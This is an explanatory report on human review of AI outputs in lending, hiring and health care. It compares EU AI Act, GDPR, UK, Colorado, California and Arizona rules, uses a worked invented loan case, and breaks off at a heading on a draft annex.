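# Human verification of AI outputs in credit, health and hiring, and the reference data behind it

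## What is checked, by whom and against which records

In human verification, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, and can reject or change it. Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and police forces all use some version of this. The reviewer usually also relies on a source outside the AI system, such as a credit file, a patient record, a register of licences or a collection of photographs. If that source is wrong, even a careful reviewer can approve a wrong output, so an assessment of verification has to cover both the reviewer and the records.

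The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter duties for AI systems that can do more harm, is most exact about who checks an output and against which records in Article 12(3). This rule covers logs for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from their faces, voices or gait without their taking part, typically at a distance. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database it searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. The log need not include the input data from a search that found no match, what the verifiers looked at, how long they took or whether they disagreed.

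The fourth item includes people because of Article 14(5). Under that rule, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can harm the person concerned, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital also makes the duty easier to meet, since the two people may belong to one organisation or several, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each separate check could be enough.

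The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Several of the European Commission's examples of remote identification are criminal investigations, such as finding a burglary suspect from a private security camera, so the exception could remove many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover, depending on national law.

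The two-person rule also applies only to systems that meet a narrow definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists three conditions: the system's purpose is to identify people, they are not actively involved, and the system compares their biometric data with a reference database. That database can be a national list of missing persons or a private company's collection of voices, and it can hold the data of a single individual. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip falls outside the definition, but it falls inside if it also compares the face with a criminal database. A police search that compares a custody photograph with a database of faces falls outside because the suspect is present and takes part. The two-person rule therefore does not cover that search,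 although a wrong match could hurt the suspect just as badly.

The Act uses "biometric verification" for the passport comparison, which a machine performs. In Article 14(5), verification means a person's check of the machine's result, and this is the sense that carries over to other fields.

The exact rule applies only to remote biometric identification. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that credit scoring, recruitment and health-insurance pricing are also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, with duties that start on 2 December 2027. The Act's requirements for these uses are similar but looser. Somebody must be able to understand the system's limits and overrule its output, and the system must keep logs that make its operation traceable. But Article 14 sets no number of reviewers for a loan or a job application, and Article 12 does not require the log to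 name the reviewer or the database. Coverage is most uneven in health. AI in medical devices comes under the Act through product-safety law, with a later start date of 2 August 2028, and the draft guidelines give claims-management tools as an example of systems outside the health-insurance category.

Article 14 is deliberately loose because it ties oversight to the risk, autonomy and context of each system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, similarly calls for formal and fail-safe oversight in its checklist on automated decisions where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter methods where it is low. Outside Europe, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries with similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

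A company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category just by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's draft, the classification follows from the system's intended purpose, which a human in the process does not change. The human's role can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, for example that it merely prepares a file. In hiring, having a manager formally make the final choice does not necessarily take a CV-screening or candidate-ranking tool out of the category, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

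### Matches, scores and drafted text

What a reviewer can usefully do depends on what the system has produced.

A match is a claim that a record belongs to a particular person. Face recognition produces matches, and so does the software that links a patient to a chart, a loan applicant to a credit file or a job candidate to an entry in a register of nurses. A match is already true or false when the reviewer checks it, and the reviewer can often compare the person and the record directly. Confirming that a credit file belongs to the applicant doesn't confirm that its contents are right.

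A score or recommendation is harder to check because no record contains the answer. The European Commission's draft describes a credit score as a representation of a person's creditworthiness, in the form of a number, a ranking or a label, which may draw on age, education, place of residence, income and payment history. The score concerns what the person will do later, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A reviewer with a single case can therefore check the inputs, look for relevant facts that the inputs leave out, and ask whether the recommendation follows the bank's policy. Judging whether the scores are accurate requires statistics over thousands of cases. Rankings add a further problem, because a recruiter who opens only the top twenty CVs cannot tell whether the twenty-first should have been among them.

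A drafted clinical note, customer letter or report contains many claims, and each may need to be checked against a different source. A clinical note can name the right drug but give the wrong dose and omit an allergy. The omission is the hardest of these errors to find because nothing on the page points to it, so the reviewer has to go back to the patient record or the recording of the consultation. Labelling the text as AI-written does not replace this check. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) argues that a label under the EU's rules shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it.

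### One loan application

Most decisions involve more than one of these outputs. For example, an invented applicant, Anna Berg, asks her bank for €15,000 to repair her roof.

The bank sends Anna Berg's name, date of birth and address to a credit agency, whose software looks for her file. She moved two years ago, and another Anna Berg of the same age still lives in her old town. The first error can occur at this step, because the software may return the other woman's file or a mixture of the two files.

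Suppose it finds the right file, but the file wrongly shows an unpaid telephone bill of €180. She paid the bill in March, but the telephone company never reported the payment.

The agency's model turns the file into a score of 480. Even with perfect data, the score could mislead. For example, the model might give weight to her short time at her current address, when she had moved for a better-paid job. The agency passes the score to the bank. The European Commission's draft expressly covers this arrangement, in which one organisation runs the scoring system and another makes the decision. The reviewer is therefore at the bank, while the file and the model are at the agency.

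At the bank, software compares an applicant's credit score of 480 with a cut-off of 500 and recommends refusal. Someone may have typed her monthly income as €2,400 instead of €4,200, which would lower her score.

A loan officer opens the case. His screen shows the score, the recommendation and two reasons, "recent default" and "short residence". The applicant's bank statement, which shows the March payment, is in a second tab. He can stop the refusal if he compares the two, but he may not open the tab if he has forty more cases to review before lunch. He is reasonably well placed to catch the unpaid bill and the mistyped income, because the evidence for both is in the application. He could catch the wrong file only if the agency sent enough of it for him to notice a strange address. He has practically no way to check the weight that the model gives to her move.

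The last item is the letter, which a language model drafts. It might give "insufficient income" as the reason for refusal when the real reason was the default on the telephone bill. Anna Berg would then focus on her payslips instead of the bill.

### Catching wrong outputs and spoiling right ones

If the officer sees the March payment but still approves the refusal because the score is low and usually right, he is showing automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14 names this bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of it. Approving case after case without looking at the evidence is usually called rubber-stamping. A decision that departs from the AI output is called an override.

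An override can be right or wrong, so measuring a reviewer's performance takes two numbers. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. For a loan, "wrong" needs a definition that can be checked, for instance that the bank's own rules, applied to the correct facts, would have led to the opposite decision.

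Neither the false override rate nor the share of errors caught is very informative alone. An officer can have a false override rate of zero by approving every recommendation, which catches no errors, or can catch every error by reversing every recommendation, including the correct ones.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The officer catches 40% of those, which leaves 60. He also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45. The bank started with 100 wrong recommendations and ends with 105 wrong decisions, after paying for the review. More generally, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, then for yes-or-no decisions the share still wrong after review is

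e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

and the review reduces the number of errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With one output in ten wrong, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. With one in fifty wrong, it has to be more than 49 times. The better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overruling it. This arithmetic counts all errors as equal, which they rarely are. A bank might accept several bad loans to avoid one unjust refusal, or the reverse, and an applicant would probably weigh the two differently from the bank.

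The two rates rest on an idea from psychology called signal detection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and has to tell them from everything else on the screen. The overseer may miss a cue because the interface hides it, because there is too little time, or because they lack attention, motivation or training. The bank statement in the second tab is such a cue, and moving it to the first screen might raise the officer's detection rate even with no change in the officer's attention, motivation or training.

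The same arithmetic can be used to estimate what the EU's two-person rule could achieve. If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong matches and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same wrong match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer alone. But either reviewer can also refuse a correct match, so with a false override rate of 5% each, the pair would turn down nearly 10% of correct matches. The misses are probably related to some degree, because both people look at the same two images and know that the machine has proposed a match. If the second reviewer also knows that the first has agreed, the gain could be very small. The benefit therefore depends on the requirement in Article 14(5) that the two people verify the match separately.

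### Before the decision and after it

All of this happens before the bank decides. A different kind of review starts when the person affected objects to a refused loan, a denied insurance claim, a rejected job application or another adverse decision. The European Commission's draft treats complaints about credit decisions as a separate stage, and places AI systems that only handle such complaints outside the high-risk category for credit.

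The two reviews can find different errors. The loan officer may see every application, but only with what is already in the file. A complaints reviewer sees only the few cases in which somebody objected, but may receive new evidence, such as the receipt for Anna Berg's telephone bill. She first has to know that she can ask for a review, and if the reason in the letter is wrong, she could collect the wrong evidence. In the meantime her roof still leaks, or in a hiring case, the employer gives the job to someone else. Complaints hardly ever reveal errors in a person's favour, because an applicant who receives a loan that she cannot afford has no refusal to complain about. If the officer misses that error, nobody may notice it until she stops paying.

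## When the law counts a review as human

If the loan officer confirms the refusal of Anna Berg's loan without opening her bank statement, a court or regulator may treat the decision as automated, even though the log shows his name.

The consequences depend on where the bank operates. The European Union and the United Kingdom place special restrictions on decisions made without real human involvement and give the affected applicants extra rights. California's rules on automated decisions don't apply to a business whose reviewers do real work. If the decision-maker saw a score, Colorado presumes that it influenced the decision unless the business can show otherwise.

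### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

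An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation may automate it only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. If any signature were enough, a bank could avoid the article by having an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions and profiling from the EU's national data protection authorities, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the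 result does not count. Organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage, but the guidelines set no minimum time for a review.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's software flagged the suspicious behaviour. Uber argued that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. One reason was that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. A record that two employees approved a decision is therefore weak evidence of human review unless there is also evidence of what they knew and did.

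### When the score is already the decision

In Anna Berg's case the score comes from a credit agency and the refusal from the bank, so each could say the other was responsible. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

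The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that had referred the case said that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not then get an explanation from the agency, which knows how the score arose, and the bank usually could not give her one.

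The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses practically everyone scoring below 500 probably meets the test, and the agency then needs one of the Article 22 exceptions even if a loan officer confirms each refusal. The test is probably not met if the bank's officers regularly depart from the score after reading the evidence.

However, the agreement rate is weak evidence of how carefully officers review the recommendations. If the recommendations are nearly always right, a careful officer will agree with nearly all of them, and so will an officer who accepts them without reading anything. The SCHUFA test can show that a score decides most cases, but not whether anyone would have noticed that Anna Berg had paid her telephone bill.

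### The United Kingdom's Article 22A

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), which it updated on 31 March 2026 and which was still a draft in June. The ICO expects the reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and to have the ability to influence it and the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

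These criteria apply to each decision about a person. If a bank checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen have no meaningful human involvement under the draft guidance, though the check may teach the bank something about its system. The review must also come before the bank applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in a particular case.

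In one ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. In another, a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats this as solely automated. Its view of the HR example is rather generous, because it does not mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late. A manager who only confirms that the clock recorded the late arrivals has checked the input but has hardly considered whether a warning is fair.

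Article 22A also requires considering how far a decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The ICO says this matters because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge. The test is therefore stricter for credit scores and candidate rankings than for a count of late arrivals.

Recruiters may not know what the profile contains. The ICO audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, sometimes from little more than a name, and that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A recruiter who sees only a final ranking cannot tell whether a guess about ethnicity went into it. Even with full authority and plenty of time, that recruiter would lack the knowledge the ICO expects.

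Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards, such as information about the decision and a way to contest it. The main restriction applies to decisions that use special category data, such as health data. These require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. Real human review therefore matters more, legally, for a UK hospital than for a UK lender that uses only payment records.

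### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about one person. Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

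Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

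A provider could comply with Article 14 by giving the loan officer a screen that shows the reasons for the score, warns him about its limits and has a button for reversing the recommendation. If the officer then confirmed forty refusals without reading any of them, the bank's decisions could still be solely automated under the GDPR. Conversely, a badly designed screen could fail Article 14, yet the decisions might not be solely automated if a conscientious officer telephoned applicants and read their documents.

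Even a real human review leaves the system's high-risk status unchanged under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed Article 14's duties for credit scoring and recruitment by sixteen months, to December 2027, and for medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide test for a human review in these fields.

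### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, covers an automated tool when it "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one on a job, a loan or a home. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The deployer must give notice that it uses the tool, explain an adverse decision afterwards, and offer "meaningful human review" on request where this is commercially reasonable, but the law does not require a person to check the output before the decision.

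The Act defines that later review in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input data and the principal factors behind it. The developer can keep its source code and model weights secret.

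Human review before the decision can help to show that the tool did not materially influence the outcome, but the Act contains no general exception for it. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that an employer remains covered even if a person reads every output, as long as the output is still a real factor in the decision. The exclusions are narrow and mostly concern tools that only summarise, organise, translate or present information. A summary of Anna Berg's application would probably fall outside the Act, but if it ended with the words "high risk", the tool would have gone beyond summarising and classified her.

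The Act left the Attorney General to work out how to tell whether an output had influenced a decision. His department's first draft, of August 2026, offered two standards for comment. Under the first, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the law would presume influence when the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Businesses would probably find the second standard easier to meet, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the October interim draft kept agreement between output and decision as part of the presumption.

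The rules the department adopted on 19 November 2026 appear to drop that condition. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The presumption therefore arises when the recruiter looks at the score, whatever they then decide.

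To rebut it, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). That person must also have had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review, the authority to conduct it independently, and enough knowledge of the subject. The employer can also point to "a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output".

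Colorado's rule requires that reviewers have enough time, which neither Article 22 nor Article 14 mentions. An officer with forty more cases to review before lunch could have training, full authority and every document on his screen, but his review might still not meet the requirement if he didn't have time to read them. The rule doesn't specify a number of minutes, so an employer would have to show what a proper review of that kind of case involves and how long its staff normally had to do one.

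### The rule's hiring example

Rule 6.3 presumes a "Material Influence" even when a hiring manager reviews work samples and interviews every candidate as well as looking at each candidate's AI score, because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision". A rebuttal will probably succeed "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, on Staney's reading the manager cannot rebut the presumption.

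The most common use of a ranking falls between these two cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer with several hundred applications whose manager mostly interviews the people at the top of the AI's list. The manager may have excellent evidence about the ten people interviewed but has none to produce about the candidate in 240th place, because nobody read that application. That candidate is also the most likely to object, and under the adopted rules, filtering or narrowing the pool can itself count as an influence.

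The rebuttal has a weakness even when the manager's review was thorough. Interview notes can show that the manager had other information and time to think about it, but they can't show that the score had no effect. A manager who has just seen a score of 43 may hear the same answers less favourably than after a score of 91. The rejected idea of recording a judgment before the score appeared would have provided better evidence on this point, but would have required many employers to change the order of their work.

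A manager's departure from the tool's output is clearer evidence of human review, but it will rarely be available when a candidate complains about a rejection, because the tool and the manager have usually agreed. Employers might be tempted to collect overrides in other cases to show that their managers think for themselves. If the tool was right in those cases, the overrides would add errors, and the quoted test does not measure whether the manager's departures were correct.

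In an October letter, the US Chamber of Commerce urged the department to narrow the presumption to the standard in the Act (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The objection has some basis, because the Act requires an effect on the outcome and the presumption of that effect rests only on the fact that somebody looked at the output. But the Act also expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions about material influence, and this one can be rebutted. An employer would normally have the evidence of how its manager worked, while a rejected candidate has almost no access to it.

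### Who is covered in Colorado, and when

The Act applies broadly to credit and hiring, but much of health care falls outside its main duties. Hospitals, health plans and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except as employers. However, a hospital that uses a covered tool to decide who gets financial assistance must tell patients about the tool's role and how to request a review. Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the Act for their insurance business.

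At the start of December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion, the department files the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final twenty days after publication.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could further delay enforcement of the Act or stop it. In *xAI v. Weiser*, before the federal district court in Colorado, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion to block the Act. By a simple count, that period ends on 17 December. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on the motion. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI may not file one.

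The Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but for a time nobody may be able to enforce it, because only the Attorney General has that power and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Once enforcement is possible, businesses will usually get sixty days to fix a violation if the Attorney General thinks it can be fixed. He can skip this grace period for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that budget, most employers are unlikely to have to prove anything about a particular hiring manager soon.

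### California's human involvement test

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that technology does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

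If a business passes California's test, the rules do not apply to that decision. The manager in Colorado's hiring example, who interviews everyone and studies their work, would probably pass if he knows what the score means and can act on his own view. In Colorado, the law applies to the same employer by default, and the employer has to produce evidence to fall outside it. California's test also has no explicit time element, although a reviewer who had only thirty seconds would find it hard to claim much analysis.

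Littler, a law firm that represents employers, presents human involvement as a way to keep a tool entirely outside California's rules, but concedes that it may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. These rules apply only to companies that meet one of the privacy law's thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's Act has no such threshold and also covers nonprofits.

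SB 947, a bill introduced in California in 2026, would add a duty to corroborate outputs when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A manager can analyse an output by studying it and judging it plausible, but corroborating it requires other evidence that supports it. For example, a manager could corroborate a claim that a driver missed twelve deliveries by checking delivery records or asking customers. There are no such records for a prediction that the driver will perform badly next year, so the manager could corroborate only the facts used to make the prediction.

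### Lending by fixed policy

All these tests suit a manager choosing among ten candidates better than they suit a lender handling thousands of small loans a day. Such a lender usually applies fixed rules, such as a minimum score, a maximum debt-to-income ratio and no recent default. It may deliberately give loan officers little discretion because they could treat the same applicant differently or discriminate. High-volume lenders can therefore object that the law requires individual judgment where they have removed it for good reasons.

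Applying a fixed rule that people wrote does not necessarily make a decision human. The ICO accepts that a shop that rejects certain payment cards is only applying a choice a person made in advance. It reserves "decision" for outcomes that involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information. A cut-off of 500 is also set in advance, but the bank applies it to a score that is itself an evaluation of Anna Berg's payment history and circumstances. Under SCHUFA, a rigid cut-off strengthens the case that the score is the decision.

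In Colorado, a lender that follows fixed policy will find the presumption hard to rebut, because an officer who may not depart from the cut-off lacks the authority that counts under the rule. The lender can still keep its policy, since failing to rebut the presumption only means that the notice, explanation and review duties apply, and the adopted rules limit what a review can cost. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), whether a human review is commercially reasonable depends on factors including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A lender that declines a review on these grounds must support that decision with specific evidence. Creditors can also use the notices they already send under federal law, if those notices meet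 Colorado's requirements too.

This answers the objection only in part. The adopted rules expressly apply the law to loan servicing and debt collection, so a lender may need reviewers for repayment plans and collections as well as for new loans. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, had complained in September about the time needed to find and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and document their work. It also warned that its members might have two months or less once the requirements were settled.

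The definition of meaningful human review also requires a person who can override the decision, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that allows no exceptions. The conflict may be small for Anna Berg's telephone bill, because a reviewer can correct the record, rerun the score and apply the same cut-off. But if the model has given too much weight to her recent move, there is no error in the data to correct, since her address is accurate, and the Act gives no right to have a score corrected. She would need a reviewer with permission to approve a loan with a score below 500.

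### The tests compared

"Not stated" means that the test has no separate requirement on the point.

| Test | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer must know | Time | Power to change | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | All relevant data | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Not stated | Authority to change the decision | Real involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, unless the score itself is the decision |
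| UK GDPR Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | Data and factors behind the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | No set length, but in every case and before the decision applies | Discretion and authority to alter it | Real involvement takes the decision outside the UK rules on automated decisions |
| AI Act Article 14(1) to (4) | Enough to interpret the output and spot faults | Capacities, limitations and automation bias | Not stated | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Required for high-risk systems, and does not change their status |
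| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Substantial information other than the output | The subject matter | Time reasonably necessary | Authority for an independent review | Can show that the tool is not covered |
| Colorado, review on request | Relevant, available primary evidence | Intended use, limitations, input categories and principal factors | Not stated in the Act | Approve, modify or override | Due after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable |
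| California's privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | How to interpret and use the output | Not stated | Make or change the decision | Real involvement takes the decision outside the rules |

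## The person who signs: qualifications, authority and liability

A review can pass the legal tests only if a suitable person carries it out, and some laws specify who that person must be. The AI Act defines this person fairly loosely. Article 26(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, has the same wording, so the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty without rewriting it.

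Of the items on that list, only support is missing from the two-person rule for biometric matches. Article 26(2) does not define support, but it would naturally include time, access to the evidence and a manager who accepts that reviewers sometimes disagree with the system. Anna Berg's loan officer has a long queue of cases, so he probably lacks that support.

Article 26(2) doesn't require a licence, a signature or a name. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show that the officer reports to the head of lending, but not that he understands the score. A bank that assigns unsuitable people is liable. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a deployer's duties. It sets no fine for the officer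 himself.

### Doctors who deny insurance claims

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. They can refuse before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorization, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Arizona and California allow only clinicians to make these refusals.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An older Arizona law, described in a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, also requires the medical director who made the denial to sign it. The signature therefore implies that the director looked at the case and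 formed a view of it.

The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The enacted text never mentions AI, although an earlier House version prohibited AI denials. The effect is similar, since software cannot be a medical director. But a director who reads the software's recommendation and then glances at the chart can claim not to have relied solely on the recommendation, and the law sets no minimum time for reviewing the chart.

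The law also doesn't specify a penalty. The earlier version had "unprofessional conduct" in its heading, which suggests that its drafters had the doctor's licence in mind, but the legislature dropped that phrase too. The doctor's licence may still be at risk. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), the Arizona Court of Appeals held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation, because the refusal was a medical decision.

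The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that determination. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A licensed general practitioner might therefore not be competent to refuse an unusual cancer treatment.

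The section of the health code that the bill amended also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial, so the doctor can call and ask why. The insurer must give the patient the clinical reasons in writing, but it has to name the professional only in letters to doctors and other providers.

If a health plan breaks these rules, the state regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by the plan is a crime. The administrative penalties fall on the plan or insurer, as a California Assembly analysis confirms, so the clinician named on the letter does not pay them. Regulators can also inspect the software. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) says that insurers must periodically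 review how their tools perform.

Both states require a clinician only for decisions against the patient. Software may still approve a request on its own, which speeds up care but means no doctor has to check for mistaken approvals.

### The Qualified Person in medicines manufacturing

The EU has required a named, personally qualified signatory for medicines for decades. A manufacturer cannot sell a batch of tablets until a Qualified Person has certified it. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) normally requires this person to have a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, plus two years of practical experience in testing medicines. A company without a Qualified Person cannot get a manufacturing licence. It must also give this person the means to do the job, such as the necessary facilities,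 and tell the authorities immediately if it replaces them unexpectedly.

The Qualified Person records in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements, and the register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. The model certificate in *Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's guidance on batch release, states that all manufacturing stages "have been carried out in full compliance" with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. For batches sold within the EU, it also certifies compliance with the product's marketing authorisation.

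Annex 16 lists three things that the Qualified Person must personally ensure: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any additional national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. The Qualified Person may rely on trained staff or outside companies for another 21 items, including complete records, finished investigations and laboratory results within specification. The Qualified Person remains responsible for these items and needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

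The Qualified Person is a more realistic model than a lone reviewer who reads everything. The Qualified Person relies on other people's work but must have grounds to trust it, from audits, test data and reports of deviations. The batch stays in quarantine or under equivalent controls until the Qualified Person certifies it. A Qualified Person who is unsure can withhold the signature, whereas a loan officer who hesitates falls behind with their work.

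If the certificate is wrong, the marketing authorisation holder remains ultimately responsible for the medicine, but the Qualified Person can face personal consequences. *Title IV Manufacture and Importation* of the directive requires member states to enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code. Member states may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin, before any failure is proved.

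The EU is replacing the directive, and the European Medicines Agency expects the transition period to last until 2028 (*Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*). The proposal moves the qualification conditions into an annex, but this brings no real relief, according to GMP News' *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

### The draft annex on AI

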